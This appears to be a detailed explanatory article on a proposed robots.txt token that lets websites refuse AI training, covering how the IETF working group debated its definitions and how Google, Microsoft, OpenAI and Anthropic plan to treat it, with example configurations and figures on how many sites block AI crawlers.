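The definition has become narrower since that poll. Keller and Thomson's late April version covered any model that "can generate content", which would have included a language model trained only to filter spam. The August version covered models used to generate content, and version 08 added the explicit exclusion for classification, ranking and scoring. If the companies follow the latest version, the effect of a refusal could change again even if a site's robots.txt file doesn't.

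Participants also disagreed about what a search engine may do with an excerpt. An earlier proposal limited search to "verbatim" excerpts, but about 75% of those who voted in April wanted to remove the word so that search engines could offer translations and text-to-speech. Some participants warned that if the draft allowed "non-substantive" changes without defining them, those changes would be hard to tell from summaries. Version 08 drops "non-substantive" and names translation, transcription and text-to-speech as examples instead.

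Participants also disagreed about whether search requires a query. Some wanted the definition of search to include news feeds that recommend articles unprompted, while others feared that this would bring in recommendation systems in general. The current definition does not mention queries, so a feed that links to articles could qualify as search.

AI use has been the hardest category to define. In June 2025, one participant argued for keeping it separate from training because the model receives the page while answering and does not learn from it. Minutes from the IETF (2025) also record the views that the category needed narrowing and that many rights holders were mainly concerned about AI summaries, translations and imitations of style. Keller and Thomson dropped the category from the September 2025 version.

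That month, *Vocabulary For Expressing AI Substitutive Usage* (Silver, 2025) suggested a category for uses likely to produce a substitute for the original. Silver works for the publisher Advance. A summary that gives every waiting time in the hospital article might qualify, because readers would no longer need the article, but a single sentence that sends readers to it probably would not. This category addresses publishers' main commercial worry, but a company would have to predict the effect on readers before it knew whether a preference applied.

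At a meeting in Zürich in October 2025, the working group tried to define categories by what an AI system produces instead of what goes into it (Open Future, *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting*, 2026). This change led to a proposed category called AI output, which would have let search engines process pages internally while giving sites a say over what users see. By March 2026 this idea had also met with criticism. One difficulty is that a chatbot's answer may reflect a page without quoting or mentioning it.

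Publishers continued to press for some control over grounding. In April, participants argued that crawling for AI answers was replacing traditional search traffic and sending small publishers fewer readers. They also said chatbots damaged publishers' reputations by attributing errors to them, such as "Frankenstein recipes". A critic replied that publishing on the open web means accepting that other people will use the information. One suggested compromise would let publishers allow generated answers only with proper attribution and links. EDRLab, a non-profit that develops e-reading software, published a participant's complaint that the group was spending too much time on search and neglecting this more important question.

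Version 08 restored the AI use category in a narrower form. The July 2025 category covered input to any trained model, including a spam filter, while the new one covers only generative models. It also excludes material that users provide directly, so a blind reader can upload a page and ask a chatbot to describe its pictures without violating a site's refusal of AI use.

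## What Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic will each do with the token

The four companies use the same definition of AI training, but each will treat a site that adds the token differently. At Google, opting out of training can also remove the site from some AI answers. Microsoft will treat training and AI answers separately, but it is retiring its older tags, so sites that rely on them have to act by 1 March 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have published much less detail.

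| Company | Start | What a refusal will cover | Existing controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Early 2027 | Gemini training, and also grounding in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, if the site does not name Google-Extended | Google-Extended stays |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | AI training only | NoArchive and NoCache stop working as AI controls on 1 March 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational" generative AI training | Rules for GPTBot and OpenAI's other crawlers stay |
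| Anthropic | Work has begun, with no date for finishing | AI training | Rules for ClaudeBot stay |

Google's announcement gives the date only as 2027. According to Rijo, Google specified "early 2027" in a note it added to its crawler documentation on the same day. Phillips gave the same dates for Google and Microsoft on 28 November.

### Google links the token to Google-Extended

If a site uses the token to refuse training and does not mention Google-Extended, Google plans to treat the site as if it had disallowed Google-Extended, Mueller wrote in the announcement that Schwartz quotes.

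Google-Extended controls grounding as well as training. Google revised its documentation in response to publishers' feedback to make clear that Google-Extended does not affect whether a site appears in Search or how it ranks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation*.

Suppose the newspaper has never mentioned Google-Extended in its robots.txt file, so the Gemini app can cite the hospital article. The newspaper then adds the token because it does not want anyone to train on its work. Once Google supports the token, the Gemini app can no longer use the article, although the newspaper never objected to the app citing it.

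Google therefore applies a refusal more widely than the vocabulary draft does, since the draft counts grounding as AI use and not as training. Kessler expects that Gemini may have fewer pages to cite in 2027, a result publishers did not intend. Businesses that build products on Gemini's grounding would notice this too.

In another respect, Google's refusal could be narrower than the draft's. The draft's definition of AI training covers any generative model, while Google-Extended covers Gemini models. If Google applies the token only through Google-Extended, a refusal might not cover Google's other generative models, such as Veo for video. But Mueller wrote that the token gives site owners "the benefit of the AI training definition developed at the IETF", which suggests that Google means to follow the whole definition. To do that while treating the token as a Google-Extended rule, Google would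 probably have to extend what Google-Extended covers.

The token will not affect AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI features in Google Search. Google governs these through the rules for Googlebot and a setting in Search Console, its tool for site owners. According to Google's help page, that setting does not affect AI training, so a site owner who wants to refuse both training and the search features has to do so in two places.

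### Whether allowing Google-Extended also allows training

A newspaper that wants Gemini to cite its articles but not to learn from them might try this:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-Agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /
```

Mueller wrote that sites specifically allowing Google-Extended can appear in the Gemini apps' answers and get clicks from them. The file above should therefore keep the newspaper in those answers. Mueller did not say whether Google would also train Gemini on the newspaper's articles.

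The newspaper's Allow line would probably let Google train on its content despite the token. Google has said it will treat the token as a Google-Extended refusal only where a site does not name Google-Extended. This newspaper names it, so under that rule the token would have no effect at Google, and the Allow line would apply to everything Google-Extended covers, including training. Mueller also said that owners can make a broad choice with the token and then use Google-Extended to tailor it for one company. Kessler reports that Google treats an explicit Google-Extended rule as the more specific of the two. Sasson found no way in Google's crawler documentation to refuse training while keeping grounding.

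Google could still apply the token to training and Google-Extended to grounding when a file contains both. That would give this newspaper what it evidently wants, and Mueller's post does not rule it out. But Google would have to split a control it has always described as one switch, and it has not announced such a change. Until it does, a newspaper that cares most about staying out of training should not allow Google-Extended.

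This is how Google will probably treat the possible combinations, once it supports the token:

| Token | Google-Extended | Gemini training | Grounding in the Gemini apps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No group | No group | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disallow | No group | Refused | Refused |
| Disallow | Disallow | Refused | Refused |
| Disallow | Allow | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Allow | Disallow | Refused | Refused |

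No row refuses training and allows grounding.

Sites with an old Google-Extended rule for only part of their content should take particular care. For example, the newspaper might have decided in 2024 to protect only its archive from Google, and then added the token in 2026 to refuse training everywhere:

```
User-Agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /archive/

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
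```

The token opts the hospital article in `/news/` out of training, but the file's older Google-Extended rule covers only the archive. If Google takes any mention of Google-Extended as the site's full instructions to Google, it could keep training on the hospital article. Google might instead check page by page whether a Google-Extended rule applies, and then the token would still protect the article. The newspaper can avoid the question by changing the older rule to `Disallow: /`.

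### Microsoft keeps training and grounding apart

Microsoft will honour the token from 1 February 2027 and will apply it only to training. A newspaper that adds the token can stay in Copilot's answers without adding anything else.

Microsoft will also let a site set its training preference for a single page, using either a meta tag in the page's HTML or an HTTP header that the server sends with the page. A header is useful for files that contain no HTML, such as photographs and PDFs. A refusal made only through a meta tag or header would reach Microsoft but not the other three companies, since the robots.txt token is the only signal all four have agreed to read.

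If a page's tag and the robots.txt file disagree, Microsoft will follow the tag, according to Sasson. The newspaper could easily make an exception, refusing training on its whole site in robots.txt and using a tag to allow it on one press release. But a mistake in a page template could also allow training on every article built from it, even if robots.txt refuses training. The vocabulary draft's default rule would favour the refusal instead, though the draft lets companies use their own method.

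For grounding, Microsoft is introducing a preference that a site can set only page by page, again with a tag or a header. It has three settings:

| Setting | Copilot and Bing's AI Mode | Grounding services that Microsoft sells to other businesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow (the default) | Can use the page | Can use the page |
| DisallowExtended | Can use the page | Cannot use the page |
| Disallow | Cannot use the page | Cannot use the page |

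The services in the last column are called Web IQ. A business that has built its own chatbot can use Web IQ to search the web and feed the results to its model. Dobler (2026) reports in *Microsoft gibt die Agenten-Suche Web IQ für Azure-Kunden frei* that Microsoft recently opened Web IQ to all customers of Azure, its cloud platform.

DisallowExtended could suit a newspaper that sells licences. For example, an AI research assistant that an insurer runs for its staff could use Web IQ to draw on the newspaper's reporting about hospitals without the insurer paying the newspaper. With DisallowExtended, the newspaper would still appear in Copilot, where readers may click through to it, but the insurer would have to go to the newspaper directly for the articles.

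The setting may reduce the newspaper's citations more than it expects, though. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* states that the infrastructure behind Web IQ also powers ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT is not Microsoft's own product, DisallowExtended might remove the newspaper's pages from what Microsoft supplies to ChatGPT. The articles could still appear in ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI has its own search crawler. A newspaper that wants as many citations as possible is safer with the default.

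Sasson notes that Disallow and DisallowExtended both reduce how often a site appears in AI answers, and that neither affects whether Bing lists the page in its ordinary search results.

### The end of NoArchive and NoCache

The new preferences replace two tags, NoArchive and NoCache. *Explaining noarchive* (Rijo, 2026) describes how NoArchive began as a request to search engines not to show the public a stored copy of a page. Google dropped NoArchive in 2024, but Microsoft had given both tags a second use in 2023, as controls over AI. A newspaper that had used NoArchive for years to stop readers from opening stored copies of its subscriber articles could therefore have opted those articles out of Copilot without meaning to.

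Microsoft will make the change in stages:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 15 December 2026 | Sites that still use NoArchive or NoCache can record a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools |
| 1 February 2027 | Microsoft begins to honour the new training and grounding preferences |
| 1 March 2027 | NoArchive and NoCache stop counting as AI controls |
| 30 September 2027 | The temporary grounding preferences expire |

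Microsoft will very likely retire the old tags on 1 March, the date given by Schwartz, Sasson and Kessler. Abu-Fadel gives 1 February. For some sites, the old tags will in effect stop working in February because of a rule about sites that mix old and new preferences.

Under that rule, once Microsoft detects a new training or grounding preference on a site, it ignores all NoArchive and NoCache tags on the site. Suppose the newspaper has 200,000 articles with NoArchive and wants to keep all of them out of AI answers. In early February, its web team tests the new grounding preference on the sports pages. Once Microsoft detects it, NoArchive stops working across the whole site, and the hospital article becomes available to Copilot even though nobody has edited that page.

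The token may well trigger the same rule, since it is one of the ways to state a training preference. If so, a newspaper that adds two lines to robots.txt to refuse training could lose its older refusal of grounding on every page. Sasson recommends adding the token now, but also replacing all the old tags before setting any new preference. A site can do both if it finishes replacing the tags by 1 February, because Microsoft does not act on the token before then.

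A page-level preference also has no effect until a crawler fetches the page again. Under Microsoft's published terms for the change, if it has found no new preference for a page by 1 March, it will treat the page as allowing grounding until it next crawls it. If Microsoft's crawler revisited 5,000 of the newspaper's articles a day from 1 February, it would reach 140,000 of them by 1 March. The other 60,000 would be open to grounding for up to 12 more days, even if the newspaper had tagged them all correctly in January. Crawlers also tend to visit old articles less often than new ones, so parts of the archive could wait much longer.

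The temporary preference in Bing Webmaster Tools, Microsoft's counterpart to Search Console, fills this gap. A site can state its wishes there once, without waiting for a crawler to visit each page. But only sites that still use NoArchive or NoCache on 15 December can use it. A newspaper that removed its old tags in November to prepare for the change would not qualify. The preference also covers only grounding, so a site that relied on NoArchive to refuse training needs the token or the new page-level training tag as well.

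A newspaper that wants to stay out of both training and AI answers at Microsoft should therefore work in this order:

1. Keep the old tags in place until at least 15 December.
2. Record the temporary grounding preference as soon as it becomes available.
3. Put the new grounding preference on every page before 1 February.
4. Make sure that the token is in robots.txt by the same date.
5. Check before 30 September that no pages still depend on the temporary preference.

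### OpenAI keeps its crawler rules

OpenAI has committed to less in writing than Google and Microsoft have. In its announcement, OpenAI said it aims to implement the token "in the coming months" and will publish details when it does. Until then, the GPTBot rule is the way to refuse OpenAI training, and it will still apply afterwards.

The announcement describes the token as a preference about "foundational generative AI training", a phrase that is not in the vocabulary draft's definition. OpenAI may mean the training of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In that case, a refusal would probably cover everything the draft counts as AI training of those models, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If OpenAI means only pretraining, the newspaper's refusal would not stop it from using the hospital article to fine-tune a chatbot. The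 promised details should clarify which meaning OpenAI intends.

It is also unclear what OpenAI will do when the token and a GPTBot rule conflict. Sasson checked both the announcement and OpenAI's crawler documentation, and neither gives an answer. The most serious conflict would arise from a file like this:

```
User-Agent: GPTBot
Allow: /

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

A newspaper could end up with this file if it first let OpenAI in and later decided to refuse AI training in general. OpenAI could follow Google and treat the GPTBot rule as a specific exception to the broad refusal, which would permit training. Mueller's post suggests that other AI companies can handle the token similarly. OpenAI could also apply the GPTBot group only to fetching and the other group to training, so that GPTBot may fetch the article but OpenAI may not train on it. This second reading fits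 Kelley's draft better, because the draft separates fetching from use. But GPTBot mainly collects training data, so OpenAI would have little reason to use it on pages it could not train on.

The reverse conflict, in which the token allows training but the file disallows GPTBot, is less of a worry. GPTBot should still stay away. But if OpenAI already had a copy of the article from OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler, it could take the token as a sign that the newspaper did not mind training on that copy. An owner who wants to refuse training can avoid this by not writing an Allow rule under the token.

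Most sites can avoid all of this by giving GPTBot and the token the same rules, as Sasson recommends. The token still helps a site that already disallows GPTBot, because opting out of training with it would cover the article itself and not just one crawler's visits. The opt-out could then also cover a copy that OpenAI obtained through OAI-SearchBot.

### Whether Anthropic already honours the token

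Reports disagree about whether Anthropic honours the token yet. Owen (2026), in *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content*, writes that only Anthropic honours it today, based on a report in The Verge that only Anthropic had adopted it so far. Abu-Fadel wrote on 10 November that Anthropic says it is rolling out support now. But Rijo and Kessler both found that no company, including Anthropic, had said it was reading the token yet.

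Kelley's email of 30 October is the best evidence of Anthropic's plans, since the other accounts appear to depend on what the company said that day. Kelley wrote only that Anthropic had started building support, without saying when it would be live. Sasson also reports Kelley as saying that support across all of Anthropic's services will take time.

This describes work in progress. The Verge's word "adopted" can be accurate if it means Anthropic had decided to support the token and begun the work, but Owen's statement that Anthropic already honours it overstates the progress. Some of Anthropic's systems may have started to read the token since October, but site owners have no good way to check, so they should keep their ClaudeBot rules until Anthropic announces that the work is complete.

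If that rule and the token conflict because a site allows ClaudeBot but refuses training, Kelley's design suggests that Anthropic could fetch the site's pages but should leave them out of its training data, since the token does not govern fetching. It would be odd for Anthropic to depart from a design its own engineer wrote, but it has made no public commitment on this point that binds it as Google's stated rule binds Google.

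### A configuration for a news site

Suppose the newspaper wants search engines to list its articles and AI systems to cite them, but does not want anyone to train on them. As of December 2026, this robots.txt file comes closest:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
User-Agent: GPTBot
User-Agent: ClaudeBot
User-Agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-Agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The four names at the top share one rule, so their instructions cannot conflict. The older names opt the newspaper out of training now, and the token will do the same at each company once that company supports it. To allow training on its press kit later, the newspaper can add `Allow: /press-kit/` to the shared group. This would let GPTBot and ClaudeBot fetch the press kit and let Google use it for both training and grounding.

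Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot and OAI-SearchBot fall under the asterisk group and may fetch everything except the drafts. Some guides suggest allowing the search crawlers by name. AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese introduction to AI preferences, gives an example that disallows GPTBot and allows OAI-SearchBot in a separate group. That works on a site with no other restrictions, but this newspaper would have to repeat the rule about drafts in OAI-SearchBot's group.

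The newspaper does not need to add any Microsoft tags, because Microsoft allows grounding by default and will take the refusal of training from robots.txt. It does need to look for old tags like this one in its page templates, and for the equivalent HTTP header:

```
<meta name="robots" content="noarchive">
```

Until 1 February this tag keeps an article out of both Microsoft's training and Copilot's answers. For the next two months, the newspaper can either leave the tag in place and do without Copilot's citations, or remove it and let Microsoft train on the article. Since models keep what they have learned and Copilot can start citing the article at any time, it seems better to leave the tag until Microsoft begins to honour the token, and then remove it. The rule that cancels old tags across a site can catch out a newspaper that wants to stay out of AI answers, but it does no harm here.

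Once all four companies support the token, the hospital article will have this status:

| Service | Can it list or cite the article? | What refuses training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Search, with AI Overviews and AI Mode | Yes | Google-Extended rule |
| Gemini apps | No | Google-Extended rule |
| Bing | Yes | Token |
| Copilot | Yes | Token |
| ChatGPT | Yes | GPTBot rule and token |
| Claude | Yes | ClaudeBot rule and token |

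Claude can still cite the article because Anthropic, like OpenAI, uses separate crawlers for search and for pages users ask about. In every row, "yes" means only that the newspaper has permitted the use, not that any company must list the article or link to it.

The Gemini apps are the one place where the newspaper cannot have what it wants. If it allows Google-Extended, it probably also allows training. It could make a partial exception for articles it considers less valuable, by taking Google-Extended out of the shared group and giving it a group of its own:

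```
User-Agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
Allow: /news-in-brief/
```

Gemini could then cite the short news items, and Google could probably train on them, but the hospital investigation would be neither cited nor used for training. The token would still opt the short items out of training at the other three companies. This may be a reasonable trade-off for a newspaper whose short items mostly repeat what other outlets report.

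The newspaper also cannot state its whole position in one place. Cooper points out that Kelley's draft has no equivalent token for search, although Google and Microsoft, which together hold almost the entire web search market, both support the draft. The file above contains no request to appear in search results. It only leaves search crawlers free to visit, and the newspaper relies on each company to treat that as permission. For AI answers, the newspaper has to rely on Microsoft's default, OpenAI's separate crawlers and Google's rules for Search.

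Meta has not committed to the token, although its spokesperson Andy Stone wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences, as Abu-Fadel reports. The newspaper would have to add Meta's training crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, to the shared group by name, along with the crawlers of any other company that has not promised to read the token.

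## The proposal's standing at the IETF and the competing signals

Kelley's draft has taken only the first step towards becoming an IETF standard. Since 2025, the AIPREF working group has been developing its own way to state the same preference in robots.txt, and several other organisations have published their own signals.

### From draft to standard

A working group's document normally becomes a standard in four steps:

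1. **Individual draft.** An author posts an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless the author renews it. Anyone can do this, and Cooper puts the number at over 1,000 a year.
2. **Adoption.** The chairs of a working group ask participants whether to take up the draft. If they agree, the group takes control of the text.
3. **Last call.** When the chairs think the text is finished, they ask the group for any remaining objections.
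4. **Review and publication.** The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), a committee of senior IETF participants, invites comments from the whole organisation and decides whether to approve the document. If it does, the IETF publishes the document as an RFC, like the robots.txt standard.

The chairs look for rough consensus rather than a majority. They judge whether the group has properly considered each serious objection, even if the group then rejected it. The chairs explained this process and the right to appeal at a meeting in Brussels in April 2025, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Rough consensus matters in a group where publishers and AI companies have opposing interests, because a company can't win an argument by sending more employees.

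The token is at step 1. The IETF's page for Kelley's draft lists no "stream", which means no part of the organisation has taken responsibility for it. Rijo notes that the draft gives "Standards Track" as its intended status, but that is only the author's aim. The draft expires on 3 May 2027.

The vocabulary and attachment drafts are at step 2. The attachment draft also began as an individual proposal, Illyes and Thomson's *Indicating Preferences Regarding Content Usage* (2025). The chairs issued a call for adoption, and a working group document then replaced that proposal. Another proposal from that spring, Canel and Madhavan's *Robots Exclusion Protocol Extension to communicate AI preferences vocabulary* (2025), expired in October 2025. Madhavan later wrote Microsoft's announcement of the token.

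### AIPREF's missed deadlines

The working group grew out of an Internet Architecture Board workshop in September 2024. The IETF chartered it in January 2025, according to its chairs in *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025). Its task is to standardise ways to express preferences about how content is collected and processed for AI "development, deployment, and use", which covers much more than training. Cooper says that work on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also helped prompt the effort.

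The group's original deadline for sending its documents to the IESG was August 2025. In July it still hoped to meet that date, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The harder problem was inference, the use of a model that has already been trained. According to a memo from Open Future (2026), participants left a design meeting in London thinking they were close to agreement, although they had rushed the discussion of inference. Two positions on inference proved irreconcilable, and the editors kept a broad category for it in the draft.

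The last call on the vocabulary in September 2025 ended without consensus. That month the IETF moved the deadline for the attachment document to August 2026, according to the group history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. In March 2026 Nottingham told participants that they had removed many of the contentious terms but made most of their progress at special meetings, according to IETF minutes. The IETF's AI-generated *Session Summary* (2026) calls the new approach a "Minimum Viable Product".

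The group missed the second deadline too. Neither draft had reached the IESG by 5 October, according to *AIPREF Content-Usage* (2026), a guide from the website-testing company Lumar. The attachment draft lapsed in May, and its editors revived it in August. Thomson's August version expires on 20 February 2027, about ten weeks before Kelley's draft does.

These delays probably explain much of the token's appeal to the four companies. A training opt-out needs only the definition of AI training, which is close to being agreed. If the companies had waited for the complete vocabulary, the opt-out would also have depended on resolving the dispute about AI use.

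### The same preference written both ways

Here again is the token refusing training on a whole site except its press kit:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

A site could express the same preference with the attachment draft's Content-Usage line:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press-kit/ train-ai=y
```

The label `train-ai` comes from the October 2025 version, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025). A site sets it to `n` to refuse training or `y` to permit it. A line without a path applies to the whole site, and the longest matching path takes precedence, as it does with the token.

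In this design, Allow and Disallow are only about fetching, and Content-Usage is only about use. That leads to several differences:

| | Token | Content-Usage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where a site can put it | robots.txt | robots.txt or an HTTP header |
| Uses it covers | AI training | Any category in the vocabulary |
| Who it addresses | Every company that reads the token | The crawlers that its group covers |
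| Pages that crawlers may not fetch | Can have a preference | Have no preference |
| Conflicting rules for the same path | Allow should win | The refusal wins |

Because each Content-Usage line belongs to a crawler's group, the newspaper could set different preferences for different companies. If it sold OpenAI a licence, it could put `train-ai=y` in GPTBot's group and `train-ai=n` in the asterisk group. But it has to repeat a general refusal in every crawler's group. If it leaves the line out of Googlebot's group, Google will find no preference.

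The token works better for pages that are closed to crawlers. Suppose the newspaper disallows its archive to all crawlers, but a data supplier has an old copy. The newspaper can still use the token to express a preference against training on those articles. It cannot do this with Content-Usage lines in robots.txt, because they apply only to pages the crawler may fetch.

Content-Usage is more useful to a newspaper that wants to distinguish between several uses. It could refuse training and permit search in one line:

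```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

A server can also send the preference in an HTTP header with each file. This would let a video site whose contributors disagree about training send a different header with each video instead of fitting millions of rules into robots.txt. The site would still have to ask its contributors what they want and store their answers.

Illyes and Thomson also specify that a crawler applies the preferences in the robots.txt file that is current when it fetches a page. A later refusal therefore takes effect only once the crawler has read the new file and fetched the page again. This rule is predictable for AI developers, but it protects publishers less than a second check before training would.

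### What existing software can read

The token's main engineering advantage, which Cooper calls its key value, is that many deployed crawlers could read it sooner because their software can already look up a group by name.

The same software may discard a Content-Usage line before it reaches the rest of the system. A developer would have to change the parser to keep the line, separate the path from the preference and return a result for each category of use.

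The token needs a smaller change. A developer has to switch off the asterisk fallback and also check that the token's group exists, because an ordinary parser treats access as allowed when it finds no rules.

For companies as large as Google and Microsoft, the saving is probably small compared with the work of excluding opted-out pages from training datasets, which both designs require. It could matter more to small developers that use ready-made parsers and have nobody to maintain them.

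The token is also slightly harder to get wrong. Its name is not case-sensitive, whereas Lumar warns that a capital letter in a Content-Usage label makes the preference unreadable. A spelling mistake is a risk in both designs because the site's owner gets no warning. Software treats a misspelt token as the name of an unfamiliar crawler, and a misspelt Content-Usage label as an unknown category.

A site can use both methods in one file. The working group could also combine them, since Cooper notes that the group may adopt Kelley's draft or move its contents into the attachment draft. Combining them seems the most sensible outcome, because the token could handle a simple refusal of training and Content-Usage could handle other uses and preferences for individual files.

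### Reaction in the working group

Kelley sent the draft to the group's mailing list nine days after its October meeting. Five people had responded in the thread by 6 November, according to the IETF's list archive (2026): Laurent Le Meur, Nate Hake, Cooper, Nottingham and JF Farny. Kelley had not replied to any of them there by that date.

Farny raised two questions about interpreting the file. One was how to distinguish "no preference", the default "allowed" and a preference in favour. With the token, the three are easy to confuse when a site has a group for the token but no rule that matches the page. Content-Usage avoids this because a page that matches none of its lines has no stated preference.

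Farny also asked which party is bound by the preferences read from a robots.txt file, and for how long. For example, a data supplier might fetch the hospital article in January, when the newspaper has no objection to training, and sell its copy to an AI developer in June. The attachment draft's timing rule would let the supplier rely on the January file. It is less clear whether the developer, which never read that file, may also rely on it.

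Two of the others had already said what they thought an opt-out should cover. Hake, who runs a travel website, had asked the group in October why it was protecting "non-consensual" AI use on behalf of users. The token does not address that use. In an article published on the same day as the reply to Kelley, Cooper objected to the lack of a search preference and noted that the industry had shifted its attention from training to inference. Cooper also noted that OpenAI had contributed little to the working group, while participants from the other three companies had been active.

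The working group does not seem to have adopted the token at the IETF's mid-November meeting in San Francisco, since Phillips still described it as an individual draft on 28 November. Nottingham had asked participants about holding another meeting in February 2027, which would give them time to discuss the draft before it expires. Kelley can keep it active longer by posting a new version.

### Whether four companies can set a standard by themselves

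Cooper, who chaired the IETF from 2017 to 2021, argues that if the largest search and AI companies support the token and site owners add it to their files, it may become the de facto way to refuse training, whatever the working group decides.

Robots.txt itself is a good precedent. A paper for the 2024 workshop, which the IETF hosts, describes how Koster's proposal became a de facto standard long before it became an RFC. Search engines followed the file, which gave site owners a reason to write one, and the IETF eventually documented the existing practice.

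Publishers also seem to prefer signals with a known recipient. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the news industry standards body IPTC, covers about 500 publishers. Of the 194 that block GPTBot by name, only 4% also have the site-wide file for the TDM Reservation Protocol, a general signal for all AI developers. The token is a general signal too, but four large companies have promised to read it.

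Content-Usage has no such promise behind it. Lumar found in October that Content-Usage appeared only in its authors' own demonstrations. Illyes, who co-wrote it, works for Google, but Google backed Kelley's token. So Cooper is probably right about the syntax. A newspaper that wants to refuse training in 2027 has far more reason to add the token than to add a Content-Usage line.

The argument is less convincing about what the token means, because the working group can still change the definition of AI training. If the group never finishes, each company may have to choose which version of the definition to use. Companies can agree on the same two lines of text and still treat a site differently, as Google's plan to apply the token to grounding in Gemini already shows.

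Formal status could also matter in Europe. The EU's code of practice refers to robots.txt "and any subsequent version", as quoted in slides from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C, 2025). If the IESG approved the attachment draft, it would update the robots.txt standard, giving Content-Usage a strong claim to be part of a later version, much stronger than an individual draft would have. The European Commission's separate work on which opt-out protocols to recognise could matter too.

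To become a de facto standard, the token would also need support from more companies than these four. Until Meta and other AI developers adopt it, it only adds another entry to the newspaper's list of crawlers.

### Rival signals

IPTC counts at least ten technical ways for publishers to refuse AI training, and its guidance of March 2026 recommends thirteen techniques. The main alternatives to the token differ in what a site can express:

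| Signal | Where it goes | What it expresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content Signals | robots.txt | Yes or no to search, AI input and AI training |
| Really Simple Licensing (RSL) | A licence file, linked from robots.txt | The terms on which others may use the content |
| TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) | A file on the site, or a tag on each page | Whether the owner reserves the right to text and data mining |
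| "Do not train" metadata | Inside an image or other file | Whether others may use that file for data mining or training |

Content Signals comes from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites for their owners. The newspaper could use it to permit search and AI answers but refuse training:

```
User-Agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The category `ai-input` covers grounding, which the token leaves out. Cloudflare's definition of training is also broader than the working group's. In *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (2025), Tremante and Romm define it as training or fine-tuning AI models, without limiting it to generative ones, so `ai-train=no` would also apply to training a spam filter. They submitted their definitions to the IETF as an individual draft, which expired in April 2026. Site owners can still use the signal, and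 they could still use the token if Kelley's draft expired.

RSL is for publishers that would allow training under certain conditions. A publisher adds a `License:` line to robots.txt with the address of a file containing its terms. These might allow free use with attribution, or require payment each time a crawler fetches a page or a model uses it in an answer. The shared opt-out cannot express such conditions. However, it takes effect once a company decides to respect it, while a request for payment also requires the company to accept the terms and pay.

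TDMRep is built around the European legal concept of text and data mining, which covers many kinds of automated analysis. The newspaper can put this tag on a page to reserve its rights:

```
<meta name="tdm-reservation" content="1">
```

The protocol can also link to a policy that explains how to obtain permission. Its reservation could cover a university that counts how often newspapers mention waiting times, even though the university trains no model. A newspaper that objects only to generative AI training would therefore refuse more than it intended. It might also not know whether it had refused grounding, since according to slides from the W3C, it is disputed whether the protocol covers inference and retrieval.

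Metadata is the best choice for photographs that other people are likely to republish. IPTC describes two forms, a data-mining field in the image's ordinary metadata and a statement in a C2PA manifest, which is a signed record of the file's origin. If a blog copies a picture from the hospital article, the metadata can stay with the copy, unlike a rule in robots.txt. But many websites remove metadata when they resize images. Illyes and Thomson also point out that each file format may need its own method and that plain text has no standard place for such a statement.

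Another signal is the informal "noai" tag, which the art site DeviantArt introduced in 2022. It is easily confused with older search tags that a single company has turned into AI controls. Google, for example, applies "nosnippet" to AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to IPTC. That tag can keep a page's text out of AI answers in Google Search, but it doesn't opt the page out of AI training.

The largest AI companies do not seem to have made a general commitment to any of these shared signals before October. OpenAI wrote that site owners had previously needed separate rules for every provider, and Google described the problem similarly. If either company had already been treating Content Signals or TDMRep as a general refusal of training, site owners would not have needed separate rules for that company.

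The newspaper can still use several signals together, because software normally ignores signals it does not recognise, but the signals should agree. If the newspaper uses the token to refuse training but leaves an old `ai-train=yes` in the same robots.txt file, a company that reads only Content Signals will conclude that training is allowed.

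## Whether crawlers obey robots.txt, and what an opt-out cannot reach

Many publishers already refuse AI crawlers, and the best-known training crawlers mostly stay away from sites whose robots.txt bars them completely. Compliance with the shared opt-out is harder to observe, because a company that honours it may still fetch an article, and the publisher has to trust the company not to train on the copy. AI developers also get copies from places the publisher does not control.

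### How many sites already refuse

IPTC surveyed about 500 publishers and recorded which AI crawlers and scrapers each robots.txt file disallows from the whole site. More publishers disallow CCBot (41.3%) than any other bot. CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit whose free archive of web pages many AI developers have used for training.

IPTC does not explain how it chose the publishers, so the figure applies only to its sample, not to the news industry as a whole. The sample includes sites that turn away IPTC's own crawler. Leaving them out would make refusals look rarer than they are. A newspaper that disallows GPTBot only from `/news/` does not count as blocking it.

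Refusals are much rarer on the web as a whole. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the top one million websites in August and September 2025:

| Name in robots.txt | IPTC's publishers, 2026 | Top one million sites, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCBot | 41.3% | 9.5% |
| GPTBot | 38.1% | 10.6% |
| ClaudeBot | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| Google-Extended | 29.9% | 8.9% |

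About 4% of the million sites also refused Googlebot, so some of these sites probably want no crawlers at all.

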